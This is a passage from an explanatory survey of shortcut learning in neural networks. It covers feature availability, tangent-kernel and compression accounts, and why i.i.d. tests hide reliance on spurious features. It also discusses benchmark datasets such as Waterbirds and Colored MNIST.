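Because both values are noisy, even the best possible classifier uses the shortcut a little. With predictivities of 90% and 85%, it should give the core value about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut value. Hermann and colleagues therefore measure only the excess. They give the trained network 900 test points that cover all combinations of z_c and z_s evenly, and count how often its answer matches the sign of each value. If A_s and A_c are the shares of matches for the shortcut and the core feature, then

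reliance = |2A_s − 1| − |2A_c − 1|

A network that uses only the shortcut has a reliance of 1, and one that uses only the core feature has a reliance of −1. If a network's answers match the shortcut in 90% of cases and the core feature in 60%, its reliance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of the best possible classifier.

When both features were 90% predictive, fully connected networks with eight layers relied more on whichever was more available. When the difference in availability was large enough, they relied more on a shortcut even though it was less predictive than the core feature. This bias increased with the number of layers. It also increased when Hermann and colleagues made the core feature harder to extract by passing it through extra nonlinear transformations.

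Networks without nonlinear units were almost unbiased, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a clear bias. The linear result is consistent with the inequality, which predicts an early lead for the stronger feature even in a linear classifier. The inequality describes the start of training, whereas Hermann and colleagues tested networks after 100 epochs of training with squared error. The best linear fit under squared error makes the same predictions however the inputs are scaled, so a linear network that trains for long enough loses its early bias toward the stronger feature.

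In images, availability can mean size. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square at random places on a canvas. The shortcut value set the circle's colour, and the core value set the square's. ResNet-18 relied more on the circle as its area grew. When they made the circle four times as available as the square, the network was biased towards the circle even when its colour was less predictive than the square's.

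This may explain why backgrounds are such common shortcuts, since a background usually covers more pixels than the object. Using waterbird photographs, Hermann and colleagues kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and varied how well the background predicted it. The network's accuracy on birds with conflicting backgrounds fell much more than the best possible classifier's would have. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or turning the background grey made the network rely more on the bird, even though none of these changes affected how well the background predicted the label.

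### Shortcuts as leading patterns of the tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel is one mathematical description of availability. It is a function K(x, x′) that measures how much a training step on image x′ changes the network's output for image x. The value is large when the two outputs depend on the same weights in the same way. In extremely wide networks, K stays almost constant during training, so we can work out from the start what the network will learn quickly.

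Mathematicians split the network's outputs over the dataset into independent patterns, the eigenfunctions of the kernel. One pattern might be "high for water backgrounds, low for land backgrounds". Each pattern has an eigenvalue λ, and under squared error the remaining error in that pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is training time. A pattern has a large eigenvalue when many examples share it strongly, because a training step on any of them then helps with the others.

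Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, apply this to linear networks and data that form clusters, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. For clusters that lie in perpendicular directions, their formulas give

λ = v + πd² and final weight = πd/(v + πd²)

where π is the cluster's share of the examples, d is the distance of its centre from the origin, and v is the average scatter of the examples around their centres. Take one cluster with 95% of the examples and another with 5%, both with d = 1:

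| | Large cluster (95%) | Small cluster (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue, scatter 0.2 | 1.15 | 0.25 |
| Final weight, scatter 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Final weight, scatter 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The network learns the large cluster's pattern 4.6 times as fast as the small cluster's. With a scatter of 0.2, its final weight on the large cluster's pattern is also about four times as large, but with almost no scatter the final weights are nearly equal. When there is scatter, putting weight on either pattern adds noise to the output for every example, and the small cluster has too few examples for the improvement on them to make up for the added error.

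This qualifies the explanation by Puli and colleagues, who attributed shortcut learning to cross-entropy favoring wide margins. Squared error does not favor wide margins, yet the larger cluster still dominates. Lim and colleagues also prove that cross-entropy with a strong penalty on large outputs leads to the same balance of features as squared error. Controlling the margins can therefore help, but it does not remove every cause of shortcut learning.

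Hermann and colleagues used the kernel to compare networks with one hidden layer. Scaling a feature up did not bias a linear network towards it. A ReLU network was more sensitive to whichever feature had the larger product of availability and mean, α·μ. If a core feature has a predictivity of 90% and a shortcut has 85%, the network becomes more sensitive to the shortcut when the shortcut is about 1.24 times as available as the core feature. The calculation gives the direction of the bias but not its size, and it assumes that the examples of each class lie close together. Lim and colleagues consider that assumption risky because real data are widely scattered.

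In a test with small networks, Lim and colleagues added a shortcut patch to the corner of digit images and widened it from 1 to 7 pixels. The wider the patch, the more closely the shortcut aligned with the leading patterns of the kernel, which agrees with the circle-and-square experiment. For a pretrained ResNet-18 on photographs of birds and faces, the labels implied by its shortcut also aligned better with these patterns than the true labels did. However, Lim and colleagues chose those shortcut labels using the network's test predictions, so this evidence is less independent. The eigenvalue can also be misleading when clusters lie at different distances from the origin, because a more distant centre increases the eigenvalue but can reduce the final weight.

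### The effect of dataset size

The number of training examples also matters, even when the share of exceptions stays the same. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this by comparing learning to data compression. Imagine sending the labels of N images to someone who already has the images. You could first send a rule for predicting the labels and then the corrections wherever the rule falls short. The best rule minimises the total number of bits:

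description length = model cost + N × excess data cost

A rule's total is the number of bits needed to describe it plus the extra bits it requires, on average, to encode N labels compared with using the true probabilities. A simple shortcut takes few bits to describe but needs a correction for every exception, so its total grows faster with N than that of a more accurate rule.

In one of Marty and colleagues' tasks, a network had to decide whether a handwritten digit was below 5, and the digit's colour agreed with the correct answer in 75% of the images. The shape of the digit determines the answer completely, so its excess data cost is 0. The excess data cost of a rule that uses only colour is

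−0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 = 0.81 bits per label

Suppose, for illustration, that the colour rule takes 10 bits to describe and the digit rule takes 2,000. The digit rule becomes the shorter description when 0.81 × N exceeds 1,990, at about 2,450 images. The same calculation for stronger correlations gives:

| Colour agrees with the label | Excess data cost of the colour rule | Images at the switch | Exceptions among them |
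|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.81 bits | 2,450 | 610 |
| 95% | 0.29 bits | 6,950 | 350 |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 24,600 | 250 |
| 100% | 0 bits | never | none |

In each of the first three rows, the network needs a few hundred exceptions to favour the core feature. Exceptions are rarer when the correlation is stronger, so finding enough of them takes more images. With a perfect correlation, as in the star-and-moon data, no number of images would be enough. Memorising the exceptions would make little difference, since that also takes bits for each one.

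More data can also make a network less reliable. In a second task, Marty and colleagues made 15% of the labels disagree with the digit, so a rule based on shape could be right at most 85% of the time. The images came equally from two sources. Red meant one label and green the other in the first source, and the meanings were reversed in the second, so colour alone did not predict the label. Each image also had a watermark, one of 50 patterns specific to its source. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could combine watermark and colour to predict every label, but this rule would fail on images from a new source.

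The digit rule needs 0.61 more bits per label here. If the watermark rule took 8,000 bits to describe and the digit rule 2,000, the switch from the digit to the watermarks would come at about 9,800 images. The trained networks did rely most on the digit at intermediate dataset sizes and moved to the watermarks as the data grew. A limited training set can therefore keep a network relying on a core feature when the alternative is a complex but more predictive shortcut.

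To predict the switching points, Marty and colleagues trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative. They estimated that feature's model cost by adding up the extra loss on new examples until the network had learned it, so a rule has a low model cost if a network needs few examples to learn it. Across different settings of the two tasks, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. This strongly supports the theory in this setting, but the predictions rely on measured learning curves, so they do not explain why colour is easier for a network to learn than shape. The tests used small fully connected networks and compared rules that each relied on a separate feature. The networks switched gradually from one feature to the other, and near a switching point they could use both at once.

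## Why a test set from the same collection hides the failure

An i.i.d. test set can show whether a network learned the core feature or a shortcut only if it contains examples where the two predict different labels. The star-and-moon data contain no such examples.

### Rules that agree on every possible test image

Let f and g be two decision rules, and let d be the probability that they give different answers for an image from the training distribution P. When they give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so their expected accuracies under P satisfy

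|accuracy of f − accuracy of g| ≤ d

If d is zero, the rules have the same expected accuracy and the same score on any actual test set. The probability that n independent test images include none on which the rules differ is (1 − d)ⁿ, which is then 1 for every n.

The position rule and the shape rule disagree only on stars in the moon quarters and moons in the star quarters. P gives those images probability zero, so the two rules would get the same score on a million new i.i.d. images from P. Cross-validation does not help, because it splits one collection into training and test parts in several ways, and every part comes from P. Under the distribution Q, where the shapes can be anywhere, the rules disagree on about half of the images, and a few dozen images are enough to tell them apart.

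Rare disagreements between two rules are also easy to miss. If the rules differ on one image in a thousand, 37% of test sets with 1,000 images contain no image on which they differ.

An i.i.d. test does catch overfitting, because an overfitted rule is wrong on images that P produces often. If each shape is 40 pixels wide and high, sits at a whole-pixel position and stays inside its quarter, a star has about 7,400 possible positions, and 2,000 random training stars cover about 24% of them. The lookup table of the 4,000 training images, guessing on any image not in the table, would then score about 62% on new i.i.d. images, compared with 100% in training. The position rule would score 100% on both the training images and the new ones.

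Sometimes the less reliable rule scores higher on an i.i.d. test set. In the watermark task of Marty and colleagues, the rule that used memorised watermarks predicted the labels better than the digit rule, so selecting the network with the highest i.i.d. test score would select one that fails on images from a new source.

### How an average hides rare exceptions

When the correlation is imperfect, an i.i.d. test set contains some exceptions, but they have little effect on the score. If m is the share of exceptions, then

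average accuracy = (1 − m) × majority accuracy + m × minority accuracy

With m = 0.05, a network that classifies 100% of the majority group and 20% of the minority group correctly has an average accuracy of 95% + 1% = 96%. A network that is 96% accurate in both groups gets the same score. If the correlation reverses, so that 95% of the images are exceptions, the first network's accuracy falls to 24% while the second's stays at 96%.

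*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the same relation for any number of groups, where the average loss is the sum of each group's loss times its share of the data. A group's weight in the average depends only on its share, however badly the network does on it.

Reporting accuracy on the minority group separately solves this problem if the test set contains enough exceptions. The table shows results for a hypothetical test set of 1,000 images, where the network correctly classifies all majority images and a fifth of the exceptions. The last column gives the exact 95% confidence interval for the minority accuracy.

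| Share of exceptions m | Expected exceptions in 1,000 images | Average accuracy | 95% interval for minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 200 | 84% | 15% to 26% |
| 0.05 | 50 | 96% | 10% to 34% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 99.2% | 3% to 56% |
| 0.005 | 5 | 99.6% | 1% to 72% |

At m = 0.01, the number of exceptions usually falls between 4 and 17. If a network gets two out of ten exceptions right, its true accuracy on exceptions could be close to zero or as high as 50%. Estimating a true accuracy of 20% to within five percentage points takes about 250 exceptions, or 25,000 test images.

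The problem gets worse when researchers use the same few exceptions to choose between networks. For most of the datasets in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the researchers chose each method's settings using validation data with only two examples from each minority group. The corrected networks scored much higher in validation than on the final test, and for the more complex spurious features, the validation scores sometimes favored the wrong settings. The study's explanation is that a long search can find a network that gets both examples right by chance. A network with 20% accuracy on a minority group has a 4% chance of doing so, and if 50 such networks made independent errors, there would be an 87% chance that at least one got both right.

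### Networks with equal scores that behave differently

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on i.i.d. data. Factors unrelated to the task, such as the random starting weights, then determine which one it returns.

One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the early case numbers determine only that difference. A growth rate of 0.2 per day fits both β = 1.2 with D = 1 and β = 0.22 with D = 50. The first pair predicts that 1.5% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts 69%. More data from the early weeks would not show which forecast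 is right.

For neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues repeated the same training several times and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements. They checked that the resulting networks had nearly equal i.i.d. scores, then ran stress tests, which examine a network's behaviour on inputs chosen to probe one particular requirement. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested them on altered versions of the test photographs and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of similar objects in unusual settings:

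| Test | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated images | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

On pixelated images, the networks' scores varied about 24 times as much as on the ordinary test, and a network's ordinary score did not predict its score on pixelated images. Networks with similar scores can also make quite different errors. On ObjectNet, the scores were close together, but two networks from the group gave different answers for 51% of the images, compared with 16% on ImageNet.

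The researchers also tested how strongly models relied on a spurious correlation between profession and gender. They trained the language model BERT from scratch five times, then trained each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are, which gave 100 models. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. To measure reliance on gender, the researchers took each model's similarity rating for pairs such as "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking", and compared it with the rating when "man" replaced "woman". Across professions, the correlation between the difference in these ratings and the actual share of women in the job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 depending on the model. A model's accuracy was a poor guide to its reliance on gender, with a rank correlation of 0.21.

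D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases like the watermark task, where a model needs the spurious feature to get the best i.i.d. score, so every well-trained model should rely on it. In an underspecified task, some models may be sound, but an i.i.d. test can't show which ones.

The star-and-moon task has features of both. The training data fit both a shape rule and a position rule, so the task is underspecified. But a fully connected network would probably learn position from almost any random start, because the first gradient step already favours it. Networks retrained with new seeds would then all fail in the same way, so small differences between runs are not evidence that a network has learned the intended rule. D'Amour and colleagues call their protocol conservative for a similar reason, since changing the seed explores only some of the rules that fit the data.

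### Does i.i.d. accuracy predict shifted accuracy?

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) give the best evidence, in *Accuracy on the Line*, that i.i.d. tests are more useful than this suggests. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large convolutional networks, and measured each one's accuracy on an i.i.d. test set and a shifted one. On most datasets, the points lay close to a straight line when the two accuracies were plotted against each other on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

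For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newer collection of the same kind, the line relating i.i.d. accuracy to shifted accuracy explained 99.7% of the variation in shifted accuracy. For satellite images from later years, it explained 98.4%. Changing the network design, the length of training or the amount of training data moved a model along the line but rarely off it. Models usually lost accuracy under the shift, but those with higher i.i.d. accuracy also did better on the shifted images.

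The trend had exceptions. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images whose shifted test set comes from a new hospital, models with an i.i.d. accuracy of 95% scored from 50% to 95% on the new images. For wildlife camera photographs, the line explained 88% of the variation among pretrained networks but only 54% among networks trained from scratch.

These results are consistent with the argument about indistinguishable rules, because Miller and colleagues compared models whose i.i.d. accuracies varied widely, whereas that argument concerns rules with the same i.i.d. accuracy. In addition, a shifted test set exposes a shortcut only if the shift breaks the correlation behind it. Newer photographs from a similar source may contain the same links between objects and backgrounds as the old ones, so a network that relies on backgrounds will do well on both.

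*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), by Olawale Salaudeen and three co-authors, makes this objection to many popular benchmarks, arguing that their test sets lack the harmful changes in spurious correlations that they are supposed to measure. An earlier version, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, argues that a benchmark is useful only if the spurious correlation reverses or becomes much weaker in the test data. Benchmarks that meet this condition do not show a strong positive trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

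*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training algorithms on seven datasets, each with images from several sources, and found that ordinary training did as well as methods designed for new distributions. This may be because relying on shortcuts rarely lowers scores on these benchmarks, in which case methods that avoid shortcuts would improve little on ordinary training.

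Averaging can hide a reversal even when the test set contains exceptions. Suppose that network A classifies 98% of the majority group and 20% of the minority group correctly, and that network B manages 94% and 60%:

| Test set | Share of exceptions | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| i.i.d. | 5% | 94.1% | 92.3% |
| Shifted | 8% | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Exceptions only | 100% | 20% | 60% |

Network A does better on both full test sets, so i.i.d. accuracy appears to predict shifted accuracy. But Network A does worse on the exceptions alone, and it would do worse on the full shifted set only if exceptions made up more than 9% of that set.

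In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched real benchmarks for such subsets. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted images each one classified correctly. They then used an optimisation procedure to select a fixed number of images so that the correlation between i.i.d. accuracy and accuracy on those images was as low as possible. They measured the final correlation on models not used in the selection.

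For wildlife photographs from a new camera location, the correlation was 0.89 on the full shifted set and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 images, about 16% of the total. For chest X-rays, it was 0.86 on the full set and −0.60 on a subset with 55,000 of the 71,433 images. In PACS, where networks are trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons and tested on sketches, a clearly negative correlation appeared only in subsets of up to 6% of the images. The effect therefore depends heavily on the dataset.

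A search through thousands of images will find some negative correlation by chance, so the result needs controls. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation of the full set. The images that models most often misclassified had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. The negative correlation persisted, but weakened, when the researchers selected images using one family of architectures and tested another family on them.

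These controls show that the reversal is not limited to a few models, but they do not prove that shortcuts cause it. Mislabelled images could produce the same pattern, because a better network more often predicts the true class and so more often disagrees with the wrong label. Salaudeen and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation. When they tested vision-language models that they had not trained on these datasets, accuracy on the selected images rose with i.i.d. accuracy, which would be surprising if many of the labels were wrong. But automatic descriptions of what the selected images had in common were too inconsistent to identify a spurious feature. In their preprint, the researchers wrote that the positive trend is "often" an artefact of averaging, and they softened this to "can be" in the published abstract.

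Label errors in the training set, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can also be enough to make i.i.d. and shifted accuracy negatively correlated, as Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line*. They also prove a lower bound on the shifted error for a linear classifier. A negative correlation is therefore a reason to look for a shortcut, but not proof that the model uses one.

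Other methods try to predict accuracy on a new source from its unlabelled images, for example by measuring how often several networks agree. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such methods and found that they fail on datasets whose groups carry a strong spurious correlation. When it instead divided PACS by category, which gave groups without such a correlation, the predictions worked, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. A plausible reason for the failures is that networks with the same shortcut agree when they are all wrong.

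Accuracy on i.i.d. test data generally seems to predict performance well on new data that keep most of the old correlations. It predicts poorly when one of those correlations breaks, so the trend across benchmarks doesn't justify skipping a direct test of that case.

### Tests that break the correlation

A shifted test reveals a shortcut when it breaks the correlation between the spurious feature and the label but keeps the core feature. The table gives the expected accuracy of several star-and-moon rules on five tests. The swapped-position test puts stars in the moon quarters and moons in the star quarters. The randomised-size test keeps the training positions but draws the areas of both shapes from the same range. The rule in the last row takes a majority vote of the other three.

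| Rule | i.i.d. | Randomised position | Swapped position | Randomised size | Position and size randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pixel count | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Position | 100% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Majority vote | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |

No single test identifies all four rules. The vote passes every test that changes only one feature, because the other two rules outvote the one that fails. It fails only when position and pixel count are both misleading, which happens in a quarter of the images when both vary at random. A network that combines several shortcuts can also pass tests that each change one feature, so testers should also vary the suspected features together.

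Swapping is more informative than randomising for testing whether a network uses position. The swapped test would separate guessing (about 50%) from a consistent position rule (0%), which the original score of 51.0% could not do. It would also distinguish a network using the position rule from one that had learned to recognise stars only in the star quarters. The second network might score no better than chance on stars elsewhere, but it would not be expected to be consistently wrong.

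The size test works as intended only if the areas of stars and moons have the same distribution. Suppose a star normally has 1,200 white pixels and a moon 900, and the tester multiplies every area by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5. Stars are still larger on average, so a rule that calls any shape with more than 1,050 white pixels a star would score about 65%. A low score doesn't prove that a network counts pixels, because it may have learned shape at only one size. If it does count pixels, it should mislabel only small stars and large moons.

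D'Amour and colleagues call tests of this kind shifted evaluations and distinguish them from two others. Stratified evaluations report accuracy separately for each group in an existing test set, and contrastive evaluations change one thing about an input and check whether the model's answer changes. A stratified evaluation needs a label for the suspected feature and enough examples that break the correlation. Testers can create the missing combinations with the other two, but only if they know which feature to change and how to change it without affecting the correct label.

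A tester can shuffle one feature across the test images, so that each image gets that feature from a randomly chosen image, as Shah and colleagues did with their joined digits and photographs. If the two classes are equally common, the shuffled feature agrees with the label half the time. If a network is 100% accurate when the feature agrees with the label and 20% accurate when it doesn't, shuffling lowers its overall accuracy from 96% to 60%.

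Shuffling a feature across images requires that it can be separated from the rest of the image. This is easy for a digit in its own half of the picture and hard for lighting or camera quality. Editing may also leave unnatural edges that lower accuracy by themselves. Swapping in the feature from another image of the same class controls for this, because it leaves similar edges but keeps the correlation. Only the additional drop in accuracy under random shuffling is then evidence of a shortcut.

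Cue-conflict images combine two features that point to different classes. In an example from Geirhos and colleagues, standard networks classify a cat with the skin texture of an elephant as an elephant. With many possible classes, the answer is more informative than right or wrong, since "cat" points to shape, "elephant" to texture and "bicycle" to neither. People can take the same test, so their answers can be compared directly with the network's. But the tester must know both cues in advance and be able to combine them in a recognisable image. A network that relies on texture in these images may still use shape when the two cues agree.

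A random split puts images from every hospital, camera or website into both the training and the test set. The tester can instead keep all images from one source for the test. D'Amour and colleagues did this with ten networks that detect an eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks differed only in their random seed, but their performance varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test. A statistical test suggested that the smaller number of photographs from the new camera type did not explain the extra variation. Two of the networks had nearly identical confidence patterns on the four familiar camera types but clearly different ones on the new type.

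Testing on a held-out source requires knowing where each image came from but not what the shortcut is, so it can reveal correlations that nobody suspected. It misses any correlation that all the sources share. If several laboratories had made star-and-moon images with the same arrangement of quarters, the position rule would still score perfectly on images from a held-out laboratory. A held-out source also stops being new once researchers use it to choose between networks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a training method for new distributions is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose the final model.

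### Looking for an unknown shortcut

Most of these tests require us to already suspect a particular shortcut. Training a model that cannot use the core feature is one way to find out whether a dataset offers any shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues recommend such baselines and mention models that answer questions about a film without seeing it. In the star-and-moon task, the baseline could be a linear classifier, since no linear rule can recognise a shape wherever it appears. Its perfect score on an i.i.d. test would show that the test does not require shape, but not which rule a larger network had learned from the same images.

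If the training set contains exceptions, the trained network's behaviour can help to locate them. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, relies on the fact that networks often fit the majority group with a shared rule and memorise the exceptions one by one. Memorised answers change more easily, so a fixed disturbance to the inputs alters the network's answers far more often on exceptions than on other examples. The method needs two passes through the network per training example and no group labels. When Kumar gave the detected photographs more influence in training, worst-group accuracy on waterbirds and landbirds rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, close to the 85.8% achieved with the true group labels. The method cannot work on the star-and-moon data, because position has no exceptions there.

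Researchers can also look inside the network. Lee, Liu and colleagues point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) that two models can behave identically for different internal reasons. They propose interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, as another kind of test. For example, researchers could see a map of the four quarters in the weights of a linear star-and-moon classifier without testing it on any shifted images.

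Larger networks are harder to interpret, and ambiguity in the training data can make it unclear what a unit in the network represents. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on texts in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A unit that responds to "doctor" also responds to "male", and sentences like those in training can't show which of the two it represents. Researchers need a sentence that mentions one without the other, such as one about a female doctor, so interpreting a unit from its responses also requires shifted inputs. Lee and colleagues add that current methods often identify features whose effects change from one context to another.

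Even careful testers may not know which groups matter. Gourabathina and colleagues give the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when new variants, vaccination and earlier infections changed which patient groups doctors needed to distinguish. A test set from the early months could not have included groups that emerged later.

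## Other datasets built with a planted correlation

The star-and-moon images follow a design that many researchers have used. The designer picks a core feature and a spurious feature that can vary independently, such as the shape of a digit and its colour. In the training set, the two features occur together in a fixed share of the images. One test set keeps that share, and another breaks the correlation by setting the spurious feature at random or reversing it. Shah and colleagues used this design when they joined digits to photographs, as did Kayhan and van Gemert with their red and green blocks.

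Suppose two classes are equally common and the spurious feature agrees with the label in a fraction *a* of the training images. A rule that follows only this feature then has accuracy *a* on test images from the same distribution, 50% when the feature is random, and 1 − *a* when the designer reverses the correlation. The designer knows these scores in advance and can compare a network's accuracy with them.

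What the training data imply depends on how reliable each feature is:

| Dataset | Core feature agrees with the label | Spurious feature agrees with the label | Rule with the fewest errors on the training distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars and moons | 100% | 100% | either |
| Waterbirds | 100% | 95% | core feature |
| Colored MNIST | 75% | 85% on average | spurious feature |

### Controls

A low score on the shifted test shows that a network relied on the spurious feature only if the network could have learned the core feature. The designer can check this by training the same network on images that contain only the core feature. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) did so for Colored MNIST, a set of red and green handwritten digits. Without colour, the network scored 73.0% on a test where the best possible score from shape alone is 75%. It could therefore learn the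 digits, and its much lower score on coloured images was due to the colour.

The two features should also match in size, brightness and contrast, or the experiment will partly measure which one is more conspicuous. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) shows how much this can matter for cue-conflict images such as the cat with elephant skin, where the texture often covers the background as well as the object. When the background was masked, 66% of the answers that matched either cue matched the shape, although earlier tests had found that the same kind of network favours texture. Two earlier groups had also removed the background and still found a texture preference. According to the study, their results differed because they used silhouettes, which lose the shape information inside the outline.

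Exact matching is often impossible because the features have no common scale, as with a digit's shape and its colour. The designer can instead swap the features' roles. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes a version of Colored MNIST in which colour is the stable feature and the digit is the unstable one. The original and swapped versions have the same statistics, so any difference in the results comes from how the network processes colours and digits.

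Finally, a single network may have learned its rule by chance or because of its architecture, so a sound experiment repeats the training with several random seeds and more than one architecture. The star-and-moon experiment compared two architectures but reported only one run of each.

### When every cue is perfect

Scimeca and colleagues also used ambiguous training data in their study of equally predictive cues. They named the design after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a clinical test in which people switch between rules for sorting cards. Colour, shape, size and orientation each had three values, giving 81 possible combinations. The training set contained only 3 of these, and the test set contained all of them.

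The fully connected network and the vision transformer relied on colour most heavily and were at chance on the other three cues. ResNet-20, a convolutional network, also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in decreasing order.

To find out why the networks relied on colour, the researchers first trained networks on all the combinations, with labels that followed a single cue. They then moved the weights a random distance away and retrained on the ambiguous images. Networks that had used colour returned to it even after large moves, and networks that had used shape, size or orientation switched to colour once the move was large enough. This suggests that weight settings that use colour are much more common than the others that fit the ambiguous images.

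Colour was also the easiest cue to represent. A network with about 1,200 parameters could fit the colour labels, while size and shape required far more. No network tested, up to about 273,000 parameters, fully fitted the orientation labels. The networks therefore relied little on orientation partly because it is hard to learn.

Scimeca and colleagues repeated the test on photographs of faces, with ethnicity, gender and age as the cues. The networks relied most on ethnicity and least on age. No single cue accounted for their perfect accuracy on the combinations seen in training, which the researchers took as a sign of another, unlabelled cue. However, a network that combined the three cues could produce the same pattern. With two values per cue, a majority vote of the three is right on every training combination and agrees with any one cue on six of the eight combinations, or 75%.

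### A single pixel

Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, tested how small a cue can be. They enlarged the photographs of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, to 224 by 224 pixels and replaced one of the 50,176 pixels in each. The new pixel's location and colour varied a little around values specific to the class. They trained two standard convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-101, and tested them in three ways:

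| Test images | Accuracy (chance is 10%) |
|---|---|
| Pixel as in training | nearly perfect |
| Pixel from another class | at or below chance |
| No added pixel | near chance, somewhat higher for ResNet-101 |

Networks trained on the unaltered photographs classified only about 90% of new ones correctly, so for these networks the pixel predicted the label more reliably than anything they could learn about the objects. This task is less ambiguous than the one with stars and moons, even though the object in each photograph also determines the label.

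Training on unaltered photographs first did not prevent the network from relying on the pixel. Malhotra and colleagues trained VGG-16 on such photographs until it reached about 90% accuracy, then continued training it on photographs that contained the pixel. Its accuracy fell to 0% when the pixel came from another class and to near chance when there was no pixel. In another experiment, only three of the ten classes had the pixel. The network classified the other seven with nearly 90% accuracy but did worse than chance on the three when the pixel was missing, probably because it had learned to associate a missing pixel with the seven unaltered classes.

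The effect weakened when fewer training images had the pixel. With the pixel in 90% of them, accuracy on images without it was about 70%. Accuracy rose when the share of training images with the pixel fell to 70%, but it still did not reach that of a network that had never seen the pixel. Weight decay, which should favour more general rules, made the results worse. Training images without the pixel encouraged the network to learn the objects but never contradicted the cue.

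### Waterbirds: exceptions in the training set

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds show the ocean or a lake, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In training, 95% of each class is on the matching background, and the other 5% contradicts the shortcut.

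The training set has 4,795 images, and 56 of them show waterbirds on land. These are 5% of the waterbirds, so the set has about 1,100 waterbirds and 3,700 landbirds, with about 180 of the landbirds on water. In the test set, half of each class is on each background, which gives enough images of each class on its less common background to measure accuracy on them. When the researchers report average accuracy, they weight each of the four combinations of bird and background by its share of the training set, so the average estimates accuracy on data distributed like the training set.

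They trained a ResNet-50 that had already learned from ordinary photographs. The results of standard training depended heavily on the settings:

| Training | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 300 epochs | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Strong weight decay | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| One epoch | 93.8% | 6.7% |

After one epoch, the network correctly classified only 7.1% of the training images in its worst group. After 300 epochs, it classified every training image correctly, including the exceptions. This fits the pattern described above, in which the network learns the stronger feature first and the exceptions later. Average accuracy stays high despite errors on waterbirds on land because they make up only 1.2% of the training set, so getting 40% of them wrong lowers the average by about half a percentage point.

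The worst-group accuracies that Kumar and Puli and colleagues reported for ordinary training differ by more than 13 percentage points, perhaps partly because of the choice of settings. The baseline matters as much as the final score when a paper reports an improvement on this dataset.

Waterbirds are also the rarer class in this dataset, so waterbirds on land are hard for a network both because their background is misleading and because there are few waterbirds to learn from. Worst-group accuracy doesn't separate these causes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also points out that three species labelled as waterbirds are landbirds. When one of these birds is on a land background, it is counted in the "waterbirds on land" group, and a network that correctly recognises it as a landbird is marked wrong.

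### Colored MNIST: a shortcut that predicts better

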